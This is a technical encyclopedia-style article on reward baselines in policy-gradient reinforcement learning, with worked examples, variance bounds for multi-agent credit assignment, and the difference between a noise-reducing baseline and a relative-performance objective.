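# Reward baselines and relative-performance objectives in multi-agent reinforcement learning

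## What are reward baselines and relative-performance objectives?

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and a learning rule makes the actions that went well more likely. Many learning rules first subtract a reference value from the reward, such as the reward the agent usually gets in that situation or the average reward of the other agents around it.

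A reward baseline is a reference value that the learning rule subtracts to make its estimates less noisy, without changing the agent's goal. A relative-performance objective makes the subtraction part of the goal, so the agent is rewarded for doing better than the reference, which is usually the performance of other agents. Both can be implemented with the same line of code. If the agent's own action can't affect the reference, the subtraction changes the noise in learning but not the goal. If the action can affect it, the agent learns to do better than the reference, regardless of which of the two the designer intended.

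### The policy gradient

A policy, usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$, gives the probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. The return $R$ is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode. Training aims to raise the expected return $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R]$, and the policy gradient $\nabla J(\theta)$ is the direction to change $\theta$ to increase it.

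The agent does not know how the environment turns actions into rewards, so it cannot differentiate the return. It does know its own action probabilities, and these are the only place where $\theta$ enters. For a single decision in situation $s$,

$$\nabla J=\sum_a \mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a]\,\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a]\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

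The middle step uses the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. The right-hand side is an average over the agent's own actions, so one action and the return that follows give an unbiased estimate of the gradient. This estimate is the return times the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken. The score points in the direction that makes the action more likely, and the return scales the step. In an episode with many actions, their scores add up.

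Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of rules REINFORCE. Part of the acronym stands for "offset reinforcement", meaning the reward minus a baseline, so the method included the subtraction from the start.

### Why the subtraction leaves the expected gradient alone

Suppose the rule uses $(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ instead. The baseline $b$ may be random, and it may depend on the situation, but given the situation it must be independent of the action. The term that the baseline adds then averages to zero:

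$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big|\,s\big]&=\mathbb{E}[b\mid s]\,\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\\&=\mathbb{E}[b\mid s]\,\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\\&=\mathbb{E}[b\mid s]\,\nabla 1=0.\end{aligned}$$

The probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, so their gradients sum to zero. Williams required the baseline to be conditionally independent of the unit's output, given the unit's input and the weights, and proved the result in an appendix.

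A baseline must not depend on the agent's action, but it can be correlated with the return, even strongly, as long as the correlation comes from luck. This correlation makes the baseline useful, because subtracting the baseline from the return then cancels some of the luck.

A baseline can safely depend on anything already settled when the agent acts, but in general not on later states. Later states can reflect the action's consequences, and if the next state reveals the reward, a baseline that subtracts that reward can cancel the whole learning signal. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the result for a baseline that depends on the current state, but then adds that it extends to baselines depending on "the current and all subsequent states", which is not true in general.

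The second condition for the cancellation is that the current policy generated the actions, or that the samples are reweighted as if it had. Large language-model training often breaks this condition because one engine generates the text while another updates the parameters, and the two compute slightly different probabilities. Engineers correct for this by weighting the samples by the ratio of the two probabilities, which they usually clip to keep it from becoming too large. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, point out that once the ratio is clipped, adding a constant to every reward changes the expected update. This happens because the weighted scores no longer average to zero.

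### A two-action example

Suppose an agent has two actions and one parameter $w$. It picks the better action with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$, currently 0.8. The better action always gives a reward of 12, and the worse one always gives 10. The score is $1-p=0.2$ for the better action and $-p=-0.8$ for the worse. The baseline is the agent's expected reward, $0.8\times12+0.2\times10=11.6$.

| | Estimate after the better action (probability 0.8) | Estimate after the worse action (probability 0.2) | Average | Variance |
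|---|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 | 10 × (−0.8) = −8 | 0.32 | 17.31 |
| Baseline 11.6 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | (−1.6) × (−0.8) = 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

The average is the same and the variance falls by a factor of 75. To get a standard error as small as the gradient itself, the agent would have to average 169 draws without the baseline, and three are enough with it. (A baseline of 10.4 would do better still in this example.)

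The signs of the updates matter as well as their sizes. Without the baseline, drawing the worse action pushes $w$ down by 8 units times the learning rate, so the agent becomes more likely to choose that action again. With the baseline, both outcomes push $w$ up. Williams noted that if rewards are always positive and the baseline is zero, a two-action learner makes a biased random walk and may settle permanently on the worse action, whereas any baseline between the two rewards moves it towards the better action at every step. Two rules with the same average step can therefore end in different places. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) went further in *Beyond variance reduction*, arguing that gradient noise and the curvature of the objective, which together govern progress in ordinary stochastic optimisation theory, do not account for learning dynamics in these problems.

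### The early analyses

Williams proved that no admissible baseline changes the average update, but he wrote that his analysis offered no basis for choosing among them. He based his recommendation, a running average of past rewards, on experiments and on earlier work by Richard Sutton, who proposed it in 1984. The running average is admissible as long as it excludes the current reward.

In *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Weaver and Tao (2001) studied tasks that go on indefinitely, with a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. They proved that as this factor approaches one, the constant baseline that minimizes variance approaches the long-run average reward. In a small three-state system, the best constant was about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4, and very near the average at 0.99. They also corrected a 1998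 claim by Peter Marbach and John Tsitsiklis that a baseline other than the average reward would introduce a bias proportional to its distance from the average. Weaver and Tao noted that the coefficient of proportionality is zero, because it is a sum of terms that are each zero by the same cancellation as above.

In *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) treated the baseline as an example of an older statistical technique, the control variate. To estimate the average of a noisy quantity, this technique subtracts a second quantity whose average is already known. If the two move together, the difference is less noisy. For a baseline, the second quantity is $b$ times the score, which has a known average of zero. They also showed that the average reward can be a suboptimal baseline, for example in a choice between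 two actions with immediate rewards. This is consistent with Weaver and Tao's theorem, which concerns the opposite extreme, where rewards far in the future count almost in full.

### Several learners at once

Each unit in Williams's network was already a learning agent, and all units received the same broadcast reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning makes the agents explicit. Its standard model is the Markov game, in which every agent chooses an action in each situation, and their combined choices, called the joint action, determine both the next situation and each agent's reward. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) divides the field by how the agents' rewards relate. In the cooperative setting, all agents usually share one reward function. In the competitive setting, the returns usually sum to zero, and mixed settings allow anything in between. In all three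 settings, an agent's expected return depends on the other agents' policies as well as its own. Because the others keep learning, the environment each agent faces keeps changing.

Shared rewards create the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which agent's actions caused a common outcome. If each agent instead receives its own reward, one can subtract its peers' rewards from it.

Reward baselines and relative-performance objectives both call for information that an agent may not have when it acts. The usual solution is centralised training for decentralised execution, which *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes as the most common of the three main types of method in the field. The agents train together, often in a simulator, with access to information about the whole group, and later each acts on its own observations alone. According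 to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), training may use the other agents' policies, their network parameters and a joint estimate of value. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this is legitimate because the central information goes into the critic, a learned estimate of expected return that is not needed after training.

That settles whether the information will be missing at execution, but not whether a baseline built from it adds bias. To avoid bias, an agent's baseline must not vary with that agent's own action, which a central critic may see as part of the joint action. The baseline can depend on the other agents' actions, provided that they chose without seeing what this agent did. *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) applies the same rule to an action with several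 components, so the baseline for one component takes in the state and all the other components. The counterfactual baseline for teams also has this form. It is the expected team outcome when one agent's action is averaged out and the other agents' actions are held fixed.

### Baseline or objective?

Suppose agent $i$ trains on $R_i-C$, where $C$ is a reference such as a peer's return. A designer could intend $C$ as a baseline in the gradient estimate, which leaves the goal as $\mathbb{E}[R_i]$, or as part of the reward, which makes the goal a relative-performance objective, $\mathbb{E}[R_i-C]$. The update is $(R_i-C)$ times the score of agent $i$'s action either way, so the designer's intention does not affect what the agent learns.

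The derivation of the policy gradient shows what the update does. Nothing in it required $R$ to be the agent's own reward, so the same steps work with $C$ in its place:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_i-C)\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_{\theta_i}(a_i\mid s)\big]=\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathbb{E}[R_i]-\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathbb{E}[C].$$

If the agent's action cannot affect $C$, the last term is zero and the agent learns to raise its own return, even if the designer meant to set up a contest. When the action can affect $C$, the last term remains and the agent learns to raise the difference. The reference is then part of the objective, even if the designer included it only as a baseline to reduce noise.

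A small case shows how much the last term can matter. Two robots take parts from one conveyor belt. Robot A either gathers, in which case both robots earn 3, or blocks the belt, in which case A earns 2 and B earns nothing. A currently does each half the time, and $w$ raises the probability of blocking. The gradient of A's own expected reward is $0.25\times(2-3)=-0.25$, so training on raw reward makes blocking rarer. The gradient of B's expected reward is $0.25\times(0-3)=-0.75$. Subtract B's reward and the update becomes $-0.25+0.75=+0.5$: A learns to block, at a cost to itself. (If B trains on the mirror-image difference, the two training rewards sum to zero.)

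If B instead has its own belt, out of A's reach, and the factory's power supply fluctuates, both robots have good and bad days together. B's reward then depends on this common noise but not on A's action. The update again averages $-0.25$, and the subtraction can remove some of the noise.

The identity assumes that the agent's parameters affect $C$ only through the actions it takes. The most common baseline is the state value, the return that the agent can expect from a situation under its current policy. The return minus the state value is the advantage. The expected advantage would be useless as an objective because it is zero under every policy. In the two-action example, $R-11.6$ averages zero at the current policy, and the corresponding difference would average zero at any other. The estimate with that baseline still averaged 0.32, the correct gradient of the reward, because the learning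 rule treats 11.6 as a fixed number while it takes the step. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) sets out the general principle that when parameters affect a cost directly, and not only through sampled choices, the direct path contributes its own gradient term. The baseline method has to leave that term out, because it would cancel the gradient of the reward. A reference can therefore change with the policy during training and still be action-independent, meaning that its distribution does not change with the action being judged.

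| Reference | Can the agent's action move it? |
|---|---|
| Constant, or running average of earlier rewards | No, if the average leaves out the current reward |
| State value | No: it depends on the situation before the action |
| Counterfactual baseline | No, if the other agents chose without seeing the action |
| Other attempts at the same task | No, if the attempts run separately and the average leaves out the attempt under judgment |
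| Peers in the same episode | Yes, unless nothing the agent does affects what its peers earn |
| Own past record | Not in the current episode; yes in later ones |

The fourth row has a harmless exception. Many systems subtract the average reward of the whole group of attempts, which includes the agent's own reward for the attempt being judged. Han and Hu show that with $G$ attempts, the resulting estimate equals the leave-one-out estimate times $(G-1)/G$. The steps are a little shorter but point in the same direction, so a slightly higher learning rate compensates.

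No such rescaling works for the fifth row. In a Markov game, each agent's reward depends on the joint action, so by default an agent can affect a peer's reward. A designer who wants to treat that reward as a baseline has to show that the agent can't affect it in the environment at hand. Simultaneous moves are not enough to show this. They ensure that the peer's current action doesn't depend on the agent's current action, but the peer's reward and later actions still can.

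## How much variance can a baseline remove?

When several agents share a reward, each agent's gradient estimate is noisy because the reward depends on every agent's exploration, meaning the random sampling of actions from its policy. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to two sources of extra noise: the other agents' sampled actions, and the changes in their policies as all agents learn at once. A baseline can only help with the noise from sampled actions.

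Suppose $n$ agents each choose, with equal probability, between an action that adds 1 to the team reward and an action that subtracts 1. Write $x_i=\pm1$ for agent $i$'s contribution and $S$ for the sum of everyone else's. If each agent has one parameter, as in the earlier two-action example, its score is $x_i/2$ and its gradient estimate is

$$(x_i+S)\cdot\frac{x_i}{2}=\frac12+\frac{x_iS}{2}.$$

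The first term is the correct gradient. The second has mean zero and variance $(n-1)/4$. With 101 agents, its standard deviation is 5, ten times the gradient, so an agent has to average 100 draws to bring the standard error down to the size of the gradient. Subtracting the state value changes nothing, because the team's expected reward is zero. Subtracting $S$, which is an admissible baseline here, makes the estimate exactly ½ on every draw.

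### How the noise grows with the team

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, worked out the general case for Markov games with a shared reward, in which the agents choose simultaneously and independently given the state. They started from the joint advantage, the amount by which the expected return after a joint action exceeds the state value. Imagine that the agents reveal their actions one at a time. Each revelation changes the expected return, and these changes add up to the joint advantage:

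$$A(s,a^1,\dots,a^n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}A^i\big(s,(a^1,\dots,a^{i-1}),a^i\big).$$

The proof is a telescoping sum, so it needs no assumption about how the agents' contributions combine. For example, take a heavy door that opens only if two agents both push. An open door is worth 10, and each agent pushes half the time, so the state value is 2.5. The first agent reveals that it is pushing, and the expected return rises to 5. The second reveals the same, and it rises to 10. The two advantages, 2.5 and 5, add up to 7.5. (In the other order the two agents would swap shares, so the decomposition doesn't settle who deserves the credit.)

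The variances also sum to the variance of the team reward. Revealing the first agent's action contributes 6.25 and revealing the second's contributes 12.5 on average, for a total of 18.75.

Kuba and colleagues then compared two gradient estimates for agent $i$. The centralised one multiplies the score by $Q(s,a)$, the expected return given everyone's actions. The decentralised one uses $Q^i(s,a^i)$, in which the other agents' actions are already averaged out. Both have the same expectation. In a given state, the centralised estimate has the higher variance, by exactly

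$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\nabla\log\pi_i(a^i\mid s)\big\|^2\,\big(Q(s,a)-Q^i(s,a^i)\big)^2\Big].$$

The second factor is the part of the return that depends on luck in the other agents' actions. Applying the decomposition to it and summing over time steps gives the bound

$$\mathrm{Var}[g_{\text{central}}]-\mathrm{Var}[g_{\text{decentral}}]\;\le\;\frac{B_i^2}{1-\gamma^2}\sum_{j\ne i}\varepsilon_j^2\;\le\;(n-1)\,\frac{(\varepsilon B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

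Here $B_i$ is the largest size of agent $i$'s score and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The largest local advantage of agent $j$, $\varepsilon_j$, is the most its action can matter when all the other agents' actions are fixed, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest of the $\varepsilon_j$. In the example with $n$ agents, $B_i=\tfrac12$, every $\varepsilon_j$ is 1 and there is only one step, so the bound is $(n-1)/4$. This equals the actual excess, so the bound can't be improved in general. The excess can be smaller than the bound in other cases, and teammates whose actions hardly matter add little noise.

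Dividing the team reward by $n$ lowers the variance, but it shrinks the gradient by the same factor as the standard deviation, so the agent needs as many samples as before.

The second bound concerns COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), a 2018 method for assigning credit in teams that subtracts the counterfactual baseline. For COMA, Kuba and colleagues proved

$$\mathrm{Var}[g_{\text{COMA}}]-\mathrm{Var}[g_{\text{decentral}}]\;\le\;\frac{(\varepsilon_iB_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

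The number of agents no longer appears in the expression, which now depends only on agent $i$'s local advantage. This advantage can still be large, for instance when one agent can undo its teammates' mistakes with a single action.

Both bounds assume that the critics are exact. In practice, a decentralised agent must learn $Q^i$ from noisy returns and relearn it whenever the other agents' policies change, so some of the noise affects the critic's training instead. The proofs also sum the variances of successive time steps as if their errors were uncorrelated, but errors within an episode may be correlated.

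### The part that no baseline can remove

Kuba and colleagues split the variance of the centralised estimate into three parts, which come from the state, the other agents' actions, and the agent's own action. They showed that a baseline that depends on the state and the other agents' actions changes only the part from the agent's own action.

This is consistent with the first example, where the baseline removed noise that came from the other agents. In that example, the other agents' actions determine $S$, and the agent's own randomly sampled action determines the sign of $S$ in the estimate. Most of the noise from the others' exploration therefore counts as variance from the agent's own action.

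In the door example, some variance remains after subtracting a baseline. The agent's expected gradient is 2.5 if the partner pushes and zero if the partner doesn't, because pushing alone achieves nothing. The table gives the variance under three baselines.

| Baseline | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.69 |
| State value (2.5) | 3.13 |
| Counterfactual baseline (5 if the partner pushes, otherwise 0) | 1.56 |

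The remaining 1.56 is the variance between 2.5 and zero, which no baseline can remove. An agent can remove it only by replacing the return with an average over what the partner might have done. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* recommends using a centralised critic to take expectations over the actions that the player doesn't control. Any error in the critic then enters the gradient directly, whereas an error in an action-independent baseline adds only noise.

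### The variance-minimising baseline

Within the part that a baseline can change, there is a best choice. Let $w=\|\nabla\log\pi_i(a^i\mid s)\|^2$ be the squared size of the score. For fixed actions of the others, the variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, $b^2\,\mathbb{E}[w]-2b\,\mathbb{E}[Qw]$ plus a constant, and its minimum is at

$$b^*(s,a^{-i})=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{a^i}\big[Q(s,a^{-i},a^i)\,w\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{a^i}[w]},$$

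where $a^{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. Any other baseline adds $(b-b^*)^2\,\mathbb{E}[w]$ to the variance. The single-agent version of the formula is older. In the earlier two-action example, with rewards of 12 and 10, it gives 10.4, and the variance falls to zero.

COMA's baseline is the plain average of $Q$ over the agent's policy, while $b^*$ gives extra weight to actions with a large score, and those are usually the rare ones. Computing the weights exactly would require the gradient of a whole network, with perhaps 10,000 parameters, for every action. Kuba and colleagues therefore took the gradient only with respect to the network's output layer, which has about as many entries as there are actions. For a softmax policy, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its output, the weight of action $a$ is then proportional to

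$$\pi(a)\,\big(1+\|\pi\|^2-2\pi(a)\big),$$

where $\|\pi\|^2$ is the sum of the squared probabilities.

In the paper's three-action example, an agent chooses with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 among actions worth 2, 1 and 100, with the other agents' actions held fixed. The COMA baseline is $0.8\times2+0.1\times1+0.1\times100=11.7$. For the optimal baseline, $\|\pi\|^2=0.66$, so the unnormalised weights are $0.8\times0.06=0.048$ for the first action and $0.1\times1.46=0.146$ for each of the others. Dividing these by their sum gives 0.14, 0.43 and 0.43. The first action's weight is 0.14 instead of 0.8, which raises the baseline to about 43.7.

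| Baseline | Value minus baseline, for the three actions | Variance | Draws until the standard error is no larger than the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 100 | 1321 | 10 |
| COMA, 11.7 | −9.7, −10.7, 88.3 | 1020 | 8 |
| Optimal, 43.7 | −41.7, −42.7, 56.3 | 673 | 5 |

(The paper gives 1015 for COMA. Its appendix enters one product as 2.327 where the multiplication gives 7.327, and with the correction the sum is 1020.)

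The best possible baseline removes about half of the variance here. It can't remove all of it because the agent has three actions, and a single number can't make three update vectors equal as it did with two updates in 10.4. Without a baseline, drawing the mediocre first action, which happens in 80% of draws, makes that action more likely. With the optimal baseline, the same draw makes it less likely, and the push away from it is more than four times as strong as under COMA.

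The optimal baseline is hard to estimate in practice. It gives 43% of its weight to an action that the agent takes only a tenth of the time, so a critic trained on the agent's own experience has few samples of that action. If the critic's estimate for that action is still far from 100, the baseline will be far from 43.7.

### The experiments of 2021

Kuba and colleagues tested the output-layer version on two benchmarks, with five random seeds per task. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, each agent controls one unit in a team fighting computer-controlled enemies. In multi-agent MuJoCo, a physics simulation, each agent moves one part of a robot, such as a leg, and all agents share one reward. MuJoCo actions are continuous, so the baseline has to be approximated from actions sampled from the policy.

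On three easy StarCraft maps, changing only COMA's baseline made training steadier and raised rewards. Harder maps were left out of this test because COMA performs badly on them. The new baseline was then tested on four hard maps and four robots with multi-agent PPO, a widely used method that limits how far one update can move the policy. On one of the hard maps, the win rate rose from zero to 90%. On the map with 27 learning agents, the reported reduction in the variance of the gradient's norm was 40%. Among the robots, the largest gain was on the six-agent HalfCheetah.

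The reductions in gradient noise on the robots were small. The standard deviation of the gradient norm fell by 3% for a three-agent Hopper and by 8% or 9% for the other three robots, and none of the four reductions was as large as twice its standard error. The theorems concern the variance of the whole gradient vector, for which this measure is only a proxy.

These tests also used a modified version of multi-agent PPO. The optimal baseline needs a critic that estimates the value of actions, so for a fair comparison Kuba and colleagues gave both versions such a critic and switched off generalised advantage estimation, a standard method of combining value estimates over several steps. The tests therefore support the optimal baseline within that modified algorithm, but they don't show that it beats the usual version of multi-agent PPO.

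### Did action-dependent baselines deliver the early gains?

Single-agent research had already had a dispute about more elaborate baselines. Several papers of the late 2010s let the baseline depend on the agent's own action. On its own, this would bias the gradient, but the agent can compute the bias and add it back:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b(s,a))\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a b(s,a)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\Big].$$

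The last term depends only on the baseline and the policy, both of which the agent knows. The papers claimed much lower variance and faster learning without added bias.

In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) measured the sources of variance and found that, on the usual benchmark tasks, learned baselines that depended on both state and action did not reduce variance more than a baseline that depended on state alone. They then read the code released with the earlier papers and found that the reported gains came from small implementation choices that departed from the published methods. They also found that a simple change in how the value function was parameterised improved performance significantly.

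An action-dependent baseline can only remove noise that comes from drawing the action, so it removes little if most of the noise comes from which states the agent reaches and what happens later in the episode. The finding doesn't carry over directly to baselines that depend on teammates' actions, because in a team of 27 the other 26 agents' action draws also add noise. The theorem about linear growth gives a reason to expect more from those baselines. The finding still shows why an ablation has to change only the baseline, as Kuba and colleagues did in the COMA comparison.

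### Does more information make a better baseline?

Work from 2025 and 2026 has examined how much a multi-agent baseline should condition on. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers groups of agents that include agent $i$, with a baseline that averages over the group's actions and holds all other agents' actions fixed. This gives COMA's baseline when the group is agent $i$ alone and the state value when it is the whole team. The paper derives the variance-minimising baseline for every group in between.

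Conditioning a baseline on more information does not always lower the variance, as a counterexample in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) shows. In ad hoc teamwork, a designer trains some of the agents, and the others have unknown policies. In the example, the trained agents play (0,0) with probability 0.2 and (1,1) with probability 0.8, and their partners are of a type that mostly plays 0 or a type that mostly plays 1. Playing (0,0) earns 0.656 on average with the first type and 0.004 with the second. A baseline that uses the whole team's history can adapt to the partners' type, and its value is 0.131 for the first type and 0.254 for the second.

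The better-informed baseline is low where (0,0) earns a lot, which increases the difference in the advantage of (0,0) between the two types from 0.652 with an uninformed baseline to 0.775.

The problem is that the informed baseline is a plain average over the trained agents' policy, so the common action (1,1) dominates it. For a policy with one parameter, the variance-minimising formula swaps the weights and gives 0.525 and 0.066, which reduces the difference to 0.194. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) gives a general result of this kind for a single policy that trains in parallel under several conditions. If the baseline uses the score-weighted formula, knowing the condition improves the variance guarantee by an amount that grows with the square of the mismatch between the values.

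The same paper shows that, over a limited training run, learning with this exact optimum can be slower and less stable than with the ordinary value baseline. Lower variance therefore doesn't guarantee better learning, as Chung and colleagues argued in 2020.

### Equal variance, different outcomes

Because the variance is a quadratic function with its minimum at $b^*$, the baselines $b^*+\epsilon$ and $b^*-\epsilon$ have exactly the same variance. Chung and colleagues used this to hold the noise constant while they changed the baseline. They trained with the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how much it changes the action probabilities. For a softmax policy with a separate parameter for each action, this means adding

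$$\alpha\,\frac{r-b}{\pi(a)}$$

to the parameter of the action just drawn, where $\alpha$ is the step size.

The test problem was a three-action bandit, a task with a single situation and no later consequences. The actions had rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the agent started with about 88% of its probability on the worst action and less than 1% on the best. Of fifteen runs with $b^*-\tfrac12$, some settled permanently on the action with reward 0.7. All fifteen runs with $b^*+\tfrac12$ reached the best action. Some runs with $b^*$, the baseline with the lowest variance, also got stuck.

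The sign of $r-b$ explains the difference. With a low baseline, the agent reinforces almost any action it takes, which Chung and colleagues called committal behaviour. With a high baseline, most rewards fall below it, so updates shift probability towards the other actions. Learning may be slower, but the agent is less likely to get stuck.

In a simpler bandit with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of 100 runs converged to the worse action, depending on the step size, with larger steps doing worse. For any fixed negative baseline in this problem, Chung and colleagues proved that the agent may choose the worse action forever, with positive probability. They also proved a stronger theorem. There is a three-action bandit in which the minimum-variance baseline can lead the agent permanently to the wrong action, while another baseline with higher variance leads to the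 best action with probability one. As in Williams's two-action case, the safe baseline lies between the best and the second-best reward. (A designer who could place it there would already know most of the answer.)

In this light, the ordinary state value looks better than its variance suggests. Its distance from the optimal baseline is

$$V-b^*=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}.$$

Late in training, the agent usually takes the good actions often, and common actions have small scores. The covariance is then negative, so the state value lies above $b^*$, on the cautious side. In Kuba and colleagues' example, the good action is rare and the state value (11.7) lies below $b^*$ (43.7). Replacing the state value with $b^*$ should therefore reduce premature commitment while the best action is still rare, and increase it once the policy favours good actions. Neither paper tests this directly.

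The proofs cover bandits with softmax policies and the natural policy gradient. With the ordinary policy gradient, Chung and colleagues proved eventual convergence in the two-action case, although in practice a negative baseline could still leave the policy near the worse action for a long time. For longer tasks they reported only experiments, which used a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and, in the farthest room, 1. Over 50 runs, low baselines made the policy nearly deterministic sooner and tended to give lower returns. The agent with a baseline of $b^*-1$ ended up reaching no goal. High baselines did better but did not reach the optimal policy.

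Another remedy is to change how the agent collects data, not the baseline. If the agent draws actions from a separate policy that keeps trying every action often enough, and reweights the samples, the learned policy converges in probability to the best action, whichever bounded baseline is used.

### How the state value limits commitment

Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, explained why the state value works as a baseline in this setting. They studied the natural policy gradient with a softmax policy that learns from the actions it samples. Without a baseline, and with positive rewards, the policy converges to a suboptimal action with positive probability. With the state value as the baseline, it converges to the best action with probability one, and the expected shortfall in reward after $t$ updates shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.

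Lower variance can't be the reason, because the update divides by the probability of the action drawn. As the policy becomes deterministic, the variance grows without limit with or without a baseline.

A baseline changes how quickly an unlucky streak makes other actions improbable. Suppose the agent repeatedly draws the same mediocre action $a$. Without a baseline, each draw adds roughly the same amount to that action's parameter, so the total probability of all other actions shrinks exponentially. The sum of these probabilities over all future draws is finite, so there is a positive chance that the agent never tries another action.

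With the baseline, each step is proportional to

$$r(a)-V=\sum_{a'\neq a}\pi(a')\,\big(r(a)-r(a')\big)\;\le\;1-\pi(a)$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. The more certain the agent becomes, the less it learns from repeating itself. The parameter grows only like $\log t$, and the probability of trying something else shrinks no faster than $1/t$. The sum of $1/t$ over all $t$ is infinite, so the agent is certain to try another action eventually. Once it has drawn better actions often enough, the state value rises above $r(a)$, and from then on every draw of $a$ makes that action less likely.

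A policy can take a long time to reach the best action. Mei and colleagues ran a bandit with 20 actions, in which the best had an average reward of about 0.97 and the second-best about 0.95, with noise of 3 in either direction. The policy started with 88% of its probability on the second-best action, and its average reward stayed near 0.95 for about 8 million updates before it moved to the best action.

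The theorem also relies on conditions that a working system doesn't meet. The baseline is the true state value, not an estimate, and when rewards are noisy, the step size depends on true average rewards that the agent doesn't know. For tasks with several states, the proof uses exact action values and requires that training can start in every state. The theorem covers only one learner in a fixed environment. In a team, the value of an action changes as teammates learn, so an agent that commits early may settle on the best response to behaviour that its teammates later abandon.

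## How can a baseline assign credit for a team reward?

A team of four agents can explore two sites. Site A is worth 10 and site B is worth 6, and the team collects each site's value once, however many agents visit it. Agents 1 and 2 go to A, agent 3 goes to B, and agent 4 stays at the base, so the team reward is 16. If every agent trains on the team reward, agent 4's update is 16 times the score of staying, which makes staying more likely, just as if agent 4 had earned the 16.

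The fourth agent's updates are still correct on average. Suppose it could visit a site C, worth 1, that no other agent can reach, and does so half the time. The team earns 17 when it goes and 16 when it stays. With one parameter for the probability of going, the two updates are 8.5 and −8, which average 0.25, the correct gradient. But each update mostly reflects what the teammates did, and once they explore too, random variation in what they earn obscures the difference of 1 that the fourth agent makes.

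### Factored and learnable rewards

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer asked what private reward each agent should train on so that the group maximises a team reward $G$. They set two requirements for this reward.

A private reward $g_i$ is factored if it ranks the agent's actions exactly as the team reward does, whatever the other agents do:

$$g_i(a_i,a_{-i})>g_i(a_i',a_{-i})\iff G(a_i,a_{-i})>G(a_i',a_{-i}).$$

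When no agent in a factored group can improve its private reward by changing only its own action, no agent can improve the team reward that way either. The team reward could still be higher if several agents changed their actions together. In the earlier door example, if neither agent is pushing, neither gains by starting alone, under the team reward or any factored private reward.

A private reward is learnable if it depends mostly on the agent's own action. Wolpert and Tumer measured the opposite, which they called opacity. It is how much the private reward changes when the other agents' actions change, divided by how much it changes when the agent's own action changes. The team reward itself is factored but becomes very opaque in a large group. They compared it to stock options, which align employees with the company but, in a large company, give them little information about the effect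 of their own work. Giving each agent a point for leaving the base would be easy to learn from but badly aligned. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that a group cannot in general have factored rewards that are also infinitely learnable for every agent. The practical problem is to find the most learnable factored reward.

Subtraction supplies a large family of factored rewards. Take $g_i=G(a_i,a_{-i})-D(a_{-i})$, where agent $i$ cannot affect $D$. For any two of its actions,

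$$g_i(a_i,a_{-i})-g_i(a_i',a_{-i})=G(a_i,a_{-i})-G(a_i',a_{-i}),$$

because $D$ cancels. The ranking is therefore the same for every choice of $D$, and the designer can choose $D$ purely to reduce noise. This is the condition for an admissible baseline again, reached from the side of incentives.

Subtracting $D$ preserves the size of every difference between team rewards, not just their ranking, so it also preserves the order of the actions' average rewards. Taking the square root of the team reward can change that order, even though the result is still factored because the square root rises whenever the reward does. Suppose one action earns the team 4 for sure, and another earns 10 or 0 depending on a teammate's coin flip. The second action is better on average, 5 against 4, but its average square root is lower, 1.58 against 2, so an agent that trains on the square root learns the wrong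 action.

Groves payment schemes in economics have the same structure. Each participant reports how much it values each possible outcome, and the organiser picks the outcome with the highest total. Participant $i$ then receives a payment equal to the others' reported values for that outcome, minus a term $h_i$ that depends only on the others' reports. Its own value plus the payment equals the total value minus $h_i$. Since participant $i$ cannot change $h_i$, it does best by making the total as large as possible, and it can do this by reporting truthfully. A common choice for $h_i$ is the highest total the others could have reached without participant $i$, which makes the payment equal to the participant's effect on the others' total reported value.

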